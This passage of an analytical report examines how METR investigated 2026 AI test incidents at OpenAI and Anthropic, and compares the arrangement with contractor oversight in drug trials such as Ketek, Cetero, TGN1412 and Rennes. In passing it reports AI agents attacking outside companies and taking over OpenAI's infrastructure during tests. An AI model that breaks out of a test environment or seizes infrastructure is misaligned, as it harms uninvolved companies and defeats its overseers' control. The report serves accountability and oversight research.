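For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two sets gave METR about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

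METR also tested whether the new set of transcripts was complete. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Based on the results, it estimated that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. This test is much better than taking a company's word that it has handed over everything, but it applies only to one message board and the agreed dates.

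The extra visits also allowed METR to correct a mistake. It had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, and discovered only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had limited METR to two days, the error would probably have reached the public.

METR still depended on OpenAI for its evidence, because it could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. It asked to speak with people who were investigating the incident, and talked at some length with nine researchers. They could explain the data and give their impressions of the agents, but an inquiry into OpenAI's decisions would also need to question whoever approved the test.

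The biggest gap in METR's investigation was that it could not use the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not run the kind of replays that later led Anthropic to change its diagnosis of its own incidents.

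There was also far too much material for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. METR therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and these agents produced well over a thousand pages. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack.

METR found that its AI analysts made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no evidence that the analysts had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had. It also says that without the analysts it could not have done the work in the time available. Using another developer's model would have removed this particular conflict of interest, although OpenAI might have had good reasons not to let a rival's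 model read its confidential transcripts.

### Do harsh reports discourage access?

METR disclosed in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it was "consciously aware" that its investigation might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected its judgement while it was drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but METR stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

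A serious argument for this kind of caution is that OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, and other developers will look at what OpenAI got in return. If the report damages OpenAI more than silence would have, the next developer may investigate alone and publish less. The public could therefore learn more from several tactful investigations than from a single harsh one.

A tactful report is also less useful to the developer, which weakens the argument. A developer benefits from an outside investigation because readers trust it more than the developer's own account. Once readers know that an investigator wants to be invited back, they will trust its favourable findings less, including the true ones. METR's admission gives readers reason to do this, but they cannot judge how much less to trust the findings because METR does not identify the passages it would have written differently.

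Some readers argued online that no other industry would call the report independent. They said OpenAI could redact the text, stop supplying free tokens, or not invite METR back, and still take credit for an independent investigation. Others objected to the small team and narrow scope, and asked why no outsider was examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. One of the harshest critics praised the investigators but objected to the terms they worked under.

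METR defends the arrangement as an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought outsiders in while its own investigation was under way, gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, and answered their questions during a busy period. When METR needed to process more data, OpenAI raised METR's usage limit for the models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

METR has the stronger argument about transcripts, because OpenAI gave it fuller data after METR complained. The claim that the report was not independent at all is also too strong, because METR published a long account of what it had not been allowed to examine, and much of the criticism draws on that account. OpenAI was open about the seven questions, but that does not resolve the complaint about the choice of questions, which barely covered OpenAI's own decisions.

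### What did Anthropic offer?

Anthropic's September agreement with METR was broader. It gave METR eight weeks, which the two could agree to extend, and Anthropic said it intended to allow as much time as METR thought necessary. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents to look for a wider pattern, which it had been unable to do at OpenAI. Anthropic's employees could also share confidential information with METR.

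In October, Anthropic announced a standing arrangement for risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic called this "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

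Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists criteria for choosing evaluators. Evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. They also need independence, which means holding no equity in the company they evaluate and not depending on it financially or operationally.

METR is fairly independent financially. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It is less clearly independent in its operations, because it uses a large number of free tokens and cannot study unreleased models without the developers' permission. Anthropic's criterion also covers only ties to the company under evaluation, not ties to other contributors.

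The October terms limited Anthropic's control over what METR could publish. Anthropic gave up any veto but kept the right to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, provided it does not reveal what Anthropic removed, but it could not undo a redaction it considered excessive.

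METR's next publications were risk reviews, not investigations of the break-ins, but they show how such rights work in practice. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report. They had begun before the October announcement, and Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future.

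The result was very different in November, when METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

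For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which was much broader than the right it had described three weeks earlier. The work had begun in August, so an older agreement may have applied, but readers of the October announcement would have expected Anthropic to have less control.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but suggested that Congress should subpoena the full version. Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, had raised a more general concern in September. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argued that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

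That objection is strongest for forecasts and risk estimates, where experts can disagree about the same evidence. Some questions about an incident are simpler. If METR reported that a named setting had left a test machine online from April to July, readers could reasonably accept this without seeing the configuration file. They would need more evidence before accepting that a manager had been reckless to approve the test.

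METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

| METR's work | Purpose | Evidence available | Company's control over the text |
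|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, published August | Incident investigation | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers; no use of the main model | Could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic, agreed September | Incident investigation | Transcripts beyond the incident dates; staff free to share confidential information | No veto and narrow redactions, if the October terms apply |
| Anthropic, published 20 October | Risk review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
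| Anthropic, published 5 November | Risk assessment | Eleven weeks on site; internal data; about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

### Could METR judge another evaluator?

By 10 November, METR did not appear to have published its investigation of the four incidents in Irregular's test environments, so it had not yet made any public finding about Irregular's part in them. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because eight weeks from September ends in late October or November, and the agreement allows for an extension.

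It is less clear whether anyone outside will report on the AISI incident. On 31 August, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR of both the Irregular incidents and the AISI incident. But the agreement it announced in September covered only the Irregular incidents, and Anthropic said it would assess the AISI transcripts itself.

Anthropic published that assessment on 23 October as *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside AISI's alignment investigation, which Anthropic called an "independent report". AISI is independent of Anthropic but was involved in the incident. Both publications set out to explain the model's behaviour. Readers who want to know how AISI came to approve the test still have to rely mainly on AISI.

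METR would not be a good choice to fill that gap. It lists AISI among its funders and describes the institute as a current partner. It also relies on the other two contributors, OpenAI and Anthropic, for access and tokens. Its staff might still reach a fair conclusion, but METR would fail a strict test of independence.

METR's experience as an evaluator helps it judge AISI's decisions but could also bias it. AISI defended its open internet access as common practice, and METR's staff are better placed than most outsiders to know whether that is true. But if METR has worked in similar ways, it may be slow to criticise the practice, because any standard it applied to AISI would also apply to its own tests. It could also be too hard on another evaluator, since evaluators depend on the same developers for access. The published evidence does not show that METR has been biased in either direction,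 but METR could remove the doubt by recusing itself from questions about AISI's decisions.

Access may be the harder problem for the Irregular incidents. METR's agreement is with Anthropic, which can provide its transcripts, access to its staff and its copies of messages with Irregular. But Anthropic cannot order Irregular's engineers to give interviews or hand over their messages to one another, so METR would need Irregular's cooperation to find out who opened the connection and why nobody noticed.

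## Who answers for a contractor's error in a drug trial?

Drug companies have long hired other firms to run parts of their clinical trials. When something goes wrong, the client and the contractor each hold some of the evidence, as Anthropic and Irregular do. Since 1987, a US rule has set out whether the client or the contractor answers to the regulator.

### Who does what

A trial's sponsor is the company or institution, such as a drug company, university or government agency, that starts the trial and takes legal responsibility for it. The sponsor usually doesn't treat patients itself. Doctors at hospitals and clinics, called trial sites, recruit the patients, obtain their consent, give them the drug and keep the records. American regulations call these doctors "investigators", but "site doctors" is a clearer name because they carry out the trial and do not inquire into its failures.

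A sponsor can hire a firm called a contract research organization (CRO) to do some or all of its work on a trial, such as designing it, choosing the site doctors or checking their records. An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, approves the plan and the consent form and is supposed to protect the patients. Some trials also have a committee that monitors the results as they come in. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can inspect the trial and stop it.

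The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online text of the regulations, sets out how these parties report to one another. A site doctor must tell the sponsor about serious harm immediately and tell the ethics committee about unexpected risks. The sponsor must monitor the sites, warn the FDA of significant new risks from the drug, and let FDA officials see and copy any of its trial records.

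If a site doctor breaks the rules, the sponsor must promptly either correct the problem or end the doctor's participation. The sponsor must notify the FDA if it removes the doctor, but the same provision doesn't require notice if the sponsor decides it has corrected the problem.

### What a sponsor can hand over

Section 312.52 of the regulations allows a sponsor to transfer any or all of its duties to a CRO, but only in writing. If the sponsor transfers only some, the document must describe each one, and any duty it doesn't describe stays with the sponsor. A CRO that accepts a duty must follow the regulations that go with it, and if it fails to, the FDA can act against it just as it could against a sponsor.

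Suppose a contract requires a contract research organization (CRO) to visit the trial sites and report its findings to the sponsor, but does not mention reporting dishonest doctors to the FDA. Any duty to make that report remains with the sponsor, even if its managers assumed the CRO would do it. Under the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the sponsor must also give the agency the CRO's name and a list of the transferred duties, so the agency knows which duties the CRO accepted before anything goes wrong.

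The main international standard, the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)*, goes further in one respect. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules, adopted it in January 2025. It took effect in the European Union that July (Kim and Livornese 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*), and the FDA issued it as final guidance in September (Galio 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

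The law firm Sidley explains in *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025) that under E6(R3), sponsors remain responsible for the work they delegate and must assess whether a contractor's services are suitable. Contractors must tell the sponsor about any incident that could affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results. A sponsor that follows both sets of rules must therefore keep overseeing a duty after a CRO has accepted it in writing.

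E6(R3) relies on the sponsor to act on what the contractor reports. In the Ketek trial, the contractor reported its concerns, but the sponsor still gave the FDA false data.

### Ketek: what the contractor saw

Aventis ran study 3014 to test the safety of its antibiotic Ketek in ordinary medical practice. In the winter of 2001 to 2002, more than 1,800 doctors enrolled about 24,000 patients. Half were supposed to receive Ketek and half another antibiotic. Aventis hired PPD, a contract research organization (CRO), to monitor the sites. Three FDA criminal investigators, a former PPD employee and PPD's chief executive later testified under oath at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008).

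The busiest site belonged to Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama. Aventis paid her $400 per patient, and she enrolled 407, although the trial plan recommended a maximum of 50 per site. Another site in the same town enrolled 12.

An Aventis auditor visited in January 2002 and left uneasy. In February, PPD sent Ann Marie Cisneros, who found a discrepancy in every consent form she checked and believed one was forged. The doctor had apparently enrolled patients within minutes of each other, and at times when her office was closed. PPD also suspected that she had split single blood samples to represent several patients.

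Cisneros phoned the ethics committee, a private company called Copernicus, on 21 February. An employee typed up a note of the call, but it stayed in a computer folder and Copernicus did nothing. Cisneros remembered speaking to the company's president, who preferred to see what Aventis would do. The president denied ever speaking to her.

Cisneros also emailed her findings to PPD's head of quality assurance and copied Aventis. On 4 March, PPD and Aventis discussed them in a conference call about possible scientific misconduct. So less than two weeks after the site visit, the sponsor knew most of what its contractor knew.

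### What Aventis did with it

Aventis ran its own investigation of the site. It asked a statistician whether the blood results looked suspiciously alike, but he lacked the baseline data for the analysis he preferred, and a comparison with another site was inconclusive. He also examined the log of enrolments, some of which were only 50 seconds apart. According to Douglas Loveland, one of the FDA agents, the statistician concluded that the doctor was very adept at using the automated telephone system.

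Kirkman-Campbell then signed notes recording that she had received more training. Copernicus received 83 of these notes three months after her site closed, and its policy at the time was not to review them. Loveland said the allegation of forgery "fell off the radar".

On 23 July 2002, Aventis submitted the study to the FDA with Kirkman-Campbell's data included, and claimed that the study met good clinical practice standards. It had told the FDA about two other site doctors, but not about her. Robert Ekey, another FDA agent, wrote in his report that when FDA reviewers later questioned Aventis, it admitted having known of problems at her site. It did not explain why it had kept her data or had not notified the agency. Senator Charles Grassley, who led a separate inquiry, testified that Aventis also said nothing about the data problems to the outside experts who advised the FDA on Ketek in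 January 2003.

Paul Chew, speaking for the merged company Sanofi-Aventis, said Aventis had submitted the study in good faith. He said it had investigated the suspicions under a documented plan but had been unable to confirm fraud, and that FDA agents had tools that sponsors lack. This defense has some merit. Most of Kirkman-Campbell's patients were real people, and many of them did not know they were in a trial. The FDA's investigators found this out by talking to patients, which Aventis had not done. Chew also said that no clear guideline told sponsors when to call the FDA. Loveland had looked for a written legal obligation and could not find one either.

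Loveland's criticism is still hard to answer. Aventis had asked whether it could prove fraud, but the FDA needed to know whether the data were reliable, and careless records are unreliable even if nobody lied. The study director had told Loveland that the data would go to the FDA unless there was reasonable proof of fraud, so an inconclusive inquiry had the same effect as a favourable one.

PPD could have called the FDA but did not. Its chief executive, Fred Eshelman, said the contract required PPD to report non-compliant doctors to Aventis, which had kept responsibility for communicating with regulators. He also conceded that, confidentiality aside, nothing in the contract prevented PPD from calling. Confidentiality was an obstacle for individual employees. After Cisneros left PPD, its lawyers telephoned her twice and advised her not to speak to the FDA without Aventis's approval and PPD's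 lawyers present.

### Who finally investigated Ketek?

An FDA inspector, Patricia Smith, visited Kirkman-Campbell between 15 and 24 October 2002, according to the FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain*. The inspection was routine, and neither company had prompted it. A court later sentenced the doctor to 57 months in prison for fraud. It treated Aventis as her victim and ordered her to repay the company.

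Robert West, the FDA agent on that case, suspected that Aventis had known about problem sites and done nothing to resolve its suspicions. In the summer of 2003 he urged the FDA's drug centre to inspect every site with more than 100 patients. The centre declined, and West heard indirectly that it lacked the staff and money.

By March 2004, the FDA's own scientific investigators had concluded in a memo that the integrity of data from all the sites "cannot be assured with any degree of confidence". Senator Grassley's office quoted the memo in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*. The FDA still approved Ketek that year and said it had not relied on study 3014.

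The FDA opened an investigation of Aventis only in March 2006, after Kirkman-Campbell said from prison that the company had known about the fraud. Loveland concluded that Aventis should have recognised the fraud, but he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had. Prosecutors declined the case because the FDA had approved the drug without relying on the study and while it was still investigating the doctor, which made a fraud conviction "highly unlikely". The FDA's own decision had therefore helped to protect Aventis from prosecution. In October 2007 the FDA reprimanded the company for poor monitoring and for failing to investigate the allegations properly (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Sanofi slammed by FDA over failure to act on Ketek fraud*, 2007).

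Congress had begun investigating the FDA's role well before that reprimand, and it met resistance. Grassley started asking questions in early 2006 and waited 18 months to interview West. The House committee had opened its own inquiry by early 2007 and had to subpoena all three agents. The FDA had the expertise and legal powers that METR lacked at OpenAI, but by 2006 it also had its own approval of the drug to defend.

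Under section 312.52, PPD had to report what it saw and Aventis had to act on it, and the FDA reprimanded Aventis. But even the people who had signed the contract disagreed about who was responsible for choosing Kirkman-Campbell for the trial. Chew told the committee that selection had been PPD's responsibility. Eshelman thought the two companies had shared it and did not know which of them had proposed her.

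### Cetero: when the contractor investigates itself

In the Cetero Research case, the contractor itself committed the misconduct. Cetero's laboratory in Houston analysed samples from people in drug trials, and many sponsors used the results in their applications to the FDA.

Accounts differ on how the affair began. Cetero Research (2011) said it had discovered that a few chemists were recording inaccurate dates and times, started an inquiry and reported itself to the FDA. CenterWatch's *Cetero says FDA's actions 'difficult to understand'* reports that six chemists had claimed pay for weekend hours they had not worked. But Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* says a former employee had accused the company of tampering with records and manipulating test data. The complaint seems to have come first, because the FDA's inspection form, *Cetero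 Research, Houston, TX 483 issued 5/7/10* (2010), describes Cetero's inquiry as an investigation of "complaint allegations" that had reached the agency in June 2009.

Three FDA agents arrived at the laboratory on 3 May 2010. The laboratory's records listed the technicians who had prepared each batch of samples, and the building's electronic key cards showed when those technicians had come in. In at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009, the listed technicians had come in after the work had supposedly begun. FDA staff inspected the laboratory again in December 2010.

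In July 2011 the FDA wrote to Cetero that the falsification was "extensive", and questioned everything the laboratory had analysed over five years, MedCity News reported. The FDA's public notice cited the company's investigation and an outside audit, along with the agency's own inspections, as grounds for acting. Cetero complained that the FDA had rejected the results of the company's "rigorous scientific analysis", according to Clinical Research News' *Cetero Responds to FDA Letter* (2011). The complaint is only partly right, because the FDA used the company's inquiry as evidence of misconduct but did not accept its assurance that the research was still valid. This seems a reasonable way to treat a contributor's account of its own conduct, since Cetero had little reason to invent wrongdoing and a strong reason to defend its data.

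Cetero's complaint about delay was fairer. It said it sent the FDA monthly reports during an 18-month inquiry and received no reply. If so, sponsors went up to two years without the regulator's view of results they might have been relying on. A contractor also has less reason to report itself if it expects the regulator to say nothing and then censure it publicly.

### What sponsors had to repeat

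The FDA made each sponsor responsible for working out how the misconduct affected its own studies. Sponsors with applications pending had to repeat the tests or have the samples reanalysed by a different laboratory, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research May Require Reevaluation*. Sponsors could use old samples only if they could show that the drug had remained stable in the freezer, according to ProPharma Group's *Cetero FDA Action* (2012).

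In 2012 the FDA narrowed its demands, according to CenterWatch's *Cetero reaches final resolution with FDA*. It accepted studies from September 2009 onward without further checks and wanted an independent audit of the data for studies from March 2008 to August 2009. Studies from before March 2008 were the most likely to need repeating. The studies accepted without further checks all came after the June 2009 complaint, when the laboratory knew it was under scrutiny.

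The FDA did not tell the public which drugs or sponsors were affected. It said it had no evidence of problems with the safety or quality of drugs already on the market, and Scientific American found that the FDA had withdrawn none of them. Withholding the names may have kept patients from abandoning sound medicines, but it also prevented doctors and outside researchers from checking the FDA's judgement for any particular drug.

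### How well does the comparison fit AI?

The table matches the roles in a drug trial with those in two of the 2026 tests.

| Role in a drug trial | Irregular's tests for Anthropic | AISI's July test |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, which starts the trial and answers for it | Anthropic | AISI |
| Supplier of the product under test | Anthropic | Anthropic, OpenAI and any other developer whose model AISI ran |
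| CRO, which does the sponsor's work under contract | Irregular | None; AISI's own staff ran the test |
| Ethics committee | None reported | None reported |
| Regulator with a right to inspect the records | None reported | None reported |
| People at risk | Outsiders who had not agreed to take part | Outsiders who had not agreed to take part |

Irregular fits the role of a CRO fairly well, but AISI is closer to a sponsor. Under the drug regulations, an organisation that starts a trial and runs it with its own employees is the sponsor, even if it is a government agency. By that reasoning, AISI would answer for its decision to leave internet access open and could not pass that responsibility to the developers whose models it used.

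Patients in a drug trial should know that they are taking part, and they have a doctor who must report serious harm. The companies that Claude broke into didn't know that a test existed, and two of them noticed nothing. AI evaluators and developers therefore can't rely on reports from the people harmed, which makes their own monitoring more important than it is in medicine.

Cetero's case also raises the question of whether Irregular's results are reliable. A model that attacks a real company during a test may get a misleading score on the simulated one, and a developer may use that score in deciding whether to release the model. Irregular, like Cetero, served several clients from one faulty facility. The FDA could warn all of Cetero's clients and tell them to use another laboratory, but Irregular's clients depended on Irregular to tell them about the problem, and nobody could order them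 to repeat a test elsewhere.

The biggest difference is that an AI evaluator is also meant to be a check on the developer it runs the test for, because its findings may show that a model is too dangerous to release. Aventis hired PPD to check the site doctors, not Aventis itself.

Close supervision by the client can help an evaluator contain the model but can also compromise its findings. A developer should inspect an evaluator's network settings, as E6(R3) would require of a sponsor, but it should not supervise the evaluator's conclusions about the model. These are hard to separate in practice, because a developer that can dismiss an evaluator for careless containment can also dismiss it after an unwelcome result and blame the containment. A break-in is both a failure of the test and a finding about the model. Under E6(R3), the contractor would report it to the client, but the Ketek case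 shows that the client may do little in response, so an AI evaluator also needs to report to someone other than the developer.

### Would a written list have settled who checked the internet connection?

Anthropic's contract with Irregular is not public and may already have included such a list. If the contract did not mention the connection, a rule like section 312.52 would have left Anthropic, as the sponsor, with the duty to check it. The misunderstanding between the two companies would then explain the error, but Anthropic would clearly have had to answer for it. If Irregular had accepted the duty in writing, it would have had to answer for the error, and under E6(R3) Anthropic would have remained responsible too.

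But section 312.52 only assigns duties that other regulations create. A drug sponsor must monitor its trial whether or not its contract mentions monitoring. If no rule requires anyone to verify that a machine used to test AI is offline, the sponsor has no duty to do so when the contract doesn't mention it. AI evaluation would need a basic set of duties before a default rule could assign them.

A list could also have helped to prevent the break-ins, because someone drafting it might have asked how each company knew that the machines were offline. But the drafter might not have thought to ask, since both companies believed they already knew the answer. Anthropic's August rules now give its own evaluators a written duty to verify isolation before each test. That duty would be stronger if the evaluator had to record each check and send the record to somebody other than Anthropic. PPD did the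 checking its contract required, but it sent its warnings to the company that wanted the drug approved.

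## Who investigated when volunteers were harmed in contractor-run trials?

In the Ketek affair, the FDA had to investigate a company while defending its own approval of that company's drug. A regulator faces the same problem when volunteers fall ill in a trial it authorised, because its permission may have been one of the causes. This happened in London in 2006 and in Rennes in 2016. In both cases, a contract research organization (CRO) was running a first-in-human trial for a foreign company, testing a drug that had previously been tested only on animals and in the laboratory. Each government let the regulator investigate, but also appointed somebody else to investigate.

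### London, 2006

The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells, and hired the contract research organisation Parexel to test it, BioWorld reported. On 13 March, Parexel gave the antibody to six healthy volunteers and a placebo to two more in its unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Within 12 hours, all six who received the antibody were in intensive care with a "cytokine storm", in which immune cells release so many signalling molecules that the inflammation damages organs. All six survived, though one lost fingers and toes.

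The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which had approved the trial, sent the leftover drug to NIBSC, a public laboratory. Scientists there found that nobody had tampered with it and that it was identical to the material used in earlier safety tests. In an interim report on 5 April, 23 days after the injuries, the MHRA said it had found no errors in how the drug was made, diluted or administered, and thought the probable cause was an effect in humans that animal studies had not predicted.

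This finding was convenient for the MHRA, since nobody can fairly blame a regulator for missing an unforeseeable danger. Mayor (2006), in *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, pointed out that the agency had not questioned how the study was carried out. The agency did not address the fact that Parexel had dosed all the volunteers together. They reacted within hours, so giving the drug to one person and waiting a day would probably have spared the other five.

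Outsourcing-Pharma's *UK regulator's suitability to investigate Parexel questioned* (2006) reported that a parliamentary committee had criticised the MHRA the year before. The BMJ and other medical journals wanted an inquiry independent of the agency, according to *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy*.

The MHRA did further inspections with German inspectors and kept to its conclusion, though its final report listed some departures from good practice. One was in the check that the two volunteers who went home that day were the two on placebo. The BBC presented this as heavy criticism of Parexel, but an MHRA spokesperson told The Pharma Letter that finding three or four such discrepancies in a trial was not uncommon.

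The health secretary, Patricia Hewitt, had meanwhile appointed an Expert Scientific Group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine. The group published its final report in December, almost nine months after the trial. It made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

Duff's group agreed with the MHRA that the drug itself had caused the injuries, but its explanation made them look less like bad luck. The antibody had acted on the target its designers intended, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe say experts*. A drug built for a human target will have weaker effects in animals, so animal tests of such drugs always carry a risk of false reassurance. The MHRA may have been unable to predict this reaction, but a regulator could have known that the animal tests were a poor guide.

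The group wanted regulators to consult independent experts before approving high-risk trials, and companies to share information about harm in unpublished trials. It did much less to establish what had happened in Parexel's unit. Applied Clinical Trials reported that its brief was to examine trials of new types of drugs, and Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials* reported a complaint that it had studied the science and not the trial itself. The Royal Statistical Society (2007) later reviewed the statistical design of such trials on its own initiative. The main official account of Parexel's conduct therefore came from the agency that had let the trial go ahead.

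### Rennes, 2016

The London trial led to a European guideline in 2007. Under it, companies were expected to justify giving a new drug to several people at once, but only if the drug seemed high-risk. The Portuguese company Bial did not classify its drug BIA 10-2474 as high-risk, and the French medicines agency, ANSM, did not object. Bial's plan therefore let a whole group of volunteers start a new repeated dose on the same day.

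Bial hoped the drug, which blocks the enzyme FAAH, would treat pain. It hired Biotrial, a contract research organization (CRO), to run the trial in Rennes. The best account of what followed is *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation d'un essai clinique*, by two government inspectors, d'Autume and Duhamel (2016).

On 6 January, Biotrial began giving 50 mg a day to six volunteers and a placebo to two others. One man fell ill on 10 January, and Biotrial sent him to hospital that evening. At eight the next morning, more than ten hours later, its staff gave the other seven their sixth dose, then phoned the hospital for news at about nine. The man's condition had worsened in the early morning, and he died on 17 January. Four others who had received the drug developed neurological symptoms.

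Biotrial and Bial stopped dosing on Monday afternoon but did not formally report the injuries to ANSM until Thursday. On Friday the health minister, Marisol Touraine, ordered two inspections, one by ANSM and one by the General Inspectorate of Social Affairs (IGAS), a government body that evaluates health and welfare policy. Prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry. Ten days later, ANSM's director convened a committee of scientists to find out how the drug had caused the injuries.

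| Inquiry | Who started it | Powers and access | Time taken | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA, 2006 | The MHRA | Inspected the trial; had the drug tested | 23 days to an interim report | The decision to dose everyone together |
| Duff group, 2006 | Health secretary | Reviewed the science; could only recommend | Almost nine months | What happened in Parexel's unit |
| ANSM inspectors, 2016 | Health minister | Inspected Biotrial's conduct and records | Preliminary findings before IGAS finished | Belonged to the agency that approved the trial |
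| ANSM's expert committee, 2016 | ANSM's director | Bial's data and a hearing with Bial; not an inspection | 12 weeks | ANSM's approval |
| IGAS, 2016 | Health minister | Trial and approval files, medical records, interviews | Four months | Quality of the volunteers' later care |
| Prosecutors, 2016 | Prosecutors | Criminal inquiry by specialised police | Still open when IGAS reported | Poor decisions that broke no criminal law |

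### What could the inspectors see?

IGAS has no general authority over drug companies, but a minister can send it to check whether they have obeyed the public health code. In a note on its methods, IGAS (2016) explained that its inspectors could demand any data on the trial's authorisation and conduct, and could question employees without telling their employer. Because Duhamel was a doctor, they could also read medical records, which the hospital had refused to give to Biotrial and Bial.

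The inspectors sign their reports personally, and neither the minister nor the head of IGAS can make them change a conclusion. They sent their draft to Bial, Biotrial, ANSM and the ethics committees, then published the replies with their own answers in a second volume. This procedure protects those under investigation without letting them redact the report.

Biotrial still considered the process unfair. According to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, it said IGAS had not given it a proper chance to answer and that the investigators had tried to apply pressure. In a statement carried in CenterWatch's *Biotrial contests Marisol Touraine's statement, disagrees with IGAS*, it also complained that journalists had the final report on the Sunday evening, while Biotrial received it only as the minister's press conference was ending the next day. The complaint about the release seems justified, but the broader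 one is harder to accept, since Biotrial had seen the draft and its objections fill many pages of the second volume.

### What did only one inquiry find?

Of the investigators, ANSM's scientists best explained what the drug did. Their *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) « Inhibiteurs de la FAAH »* (2016) concluded that BIA 10-2474 had most likely built up in the brain and bound to something other than its intended target, the enzyme FAAH. About 5 mg was enough to block the enzyme almost completely in humans, and the injured volunteers were taking ten times that dose. Earlier increases in the repeated dose had doubled it, but the last one multiplied it by two and a half. Bial and Biotrial chose that last dose when they had blood measurements from the 10 mg group but not yet from the 20 mg group.

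The committee did not think ANSM could have foreseen how strongly humans would respond, because only animal data existed when it approved the trial. But Bial and Biotrial could have revised their plan once the volunteers' results came in.

It also found that an unfavourable comparison had disappeared from the brochure in which Bial summarised its research for the doctors running the trial, and on which ANSM relied. In tests on mice, BIA 10-2474 had relieved pain clearly less well than an existing drug. Pink Sheet's *French Ask Bial For More Preclinical Data On FAAH Inhibitor* reported that the committee had to request further data from Bial. The inspectors remarked that companies tend to give regulators only what they ask for, to protect trade secrets and avoid delay.

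The committee's chair, Bernard Bégaud, told reporters that a drug should at least have a chance of being useful before anyone tests it on people. Bial replied that the report had "identified no failure to comply with current rules and guidelines", according to Medical Xpress (2016). Bial's reply was accurate, but the committee had written that the trial followed the letter of the rules more than their spirit.

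IGAS found out how Biotrial came to give the sixth dose. Biotrial's staff told the inspectors that they had expected the sick man to come back and that the hospital had not called. "Nobody asked themselves the question," one said. The inspectors found three major failings: Biotrial did not ask about the man's condition before dosing the others, did not tell the others what had happened or ask whether they still consented, and reported late. They also held Bial responsible for the late report, and blamed both companies for not being cautious enough in choosing the dose.

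Biotrial answered that no rule required it to ask the hospital for news, that the hospital's doctors had a duty to inform it, and that nothing significant was known at eight o'clock. The inspectors replied that they were criticising Biotrial for not trying to find out. The inspectors' argument is stronger, because a CRO with volunteers waiting for their next dose has more reason to get in touch than an emergency doctor who may never have seen the trial plan.

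The contract between Bial and Biotrial divided most of the work on adverse events but did not specify who would report a new danger to the authorities. The American rule on written transfers leaves such unassigned duties with the sponsor.

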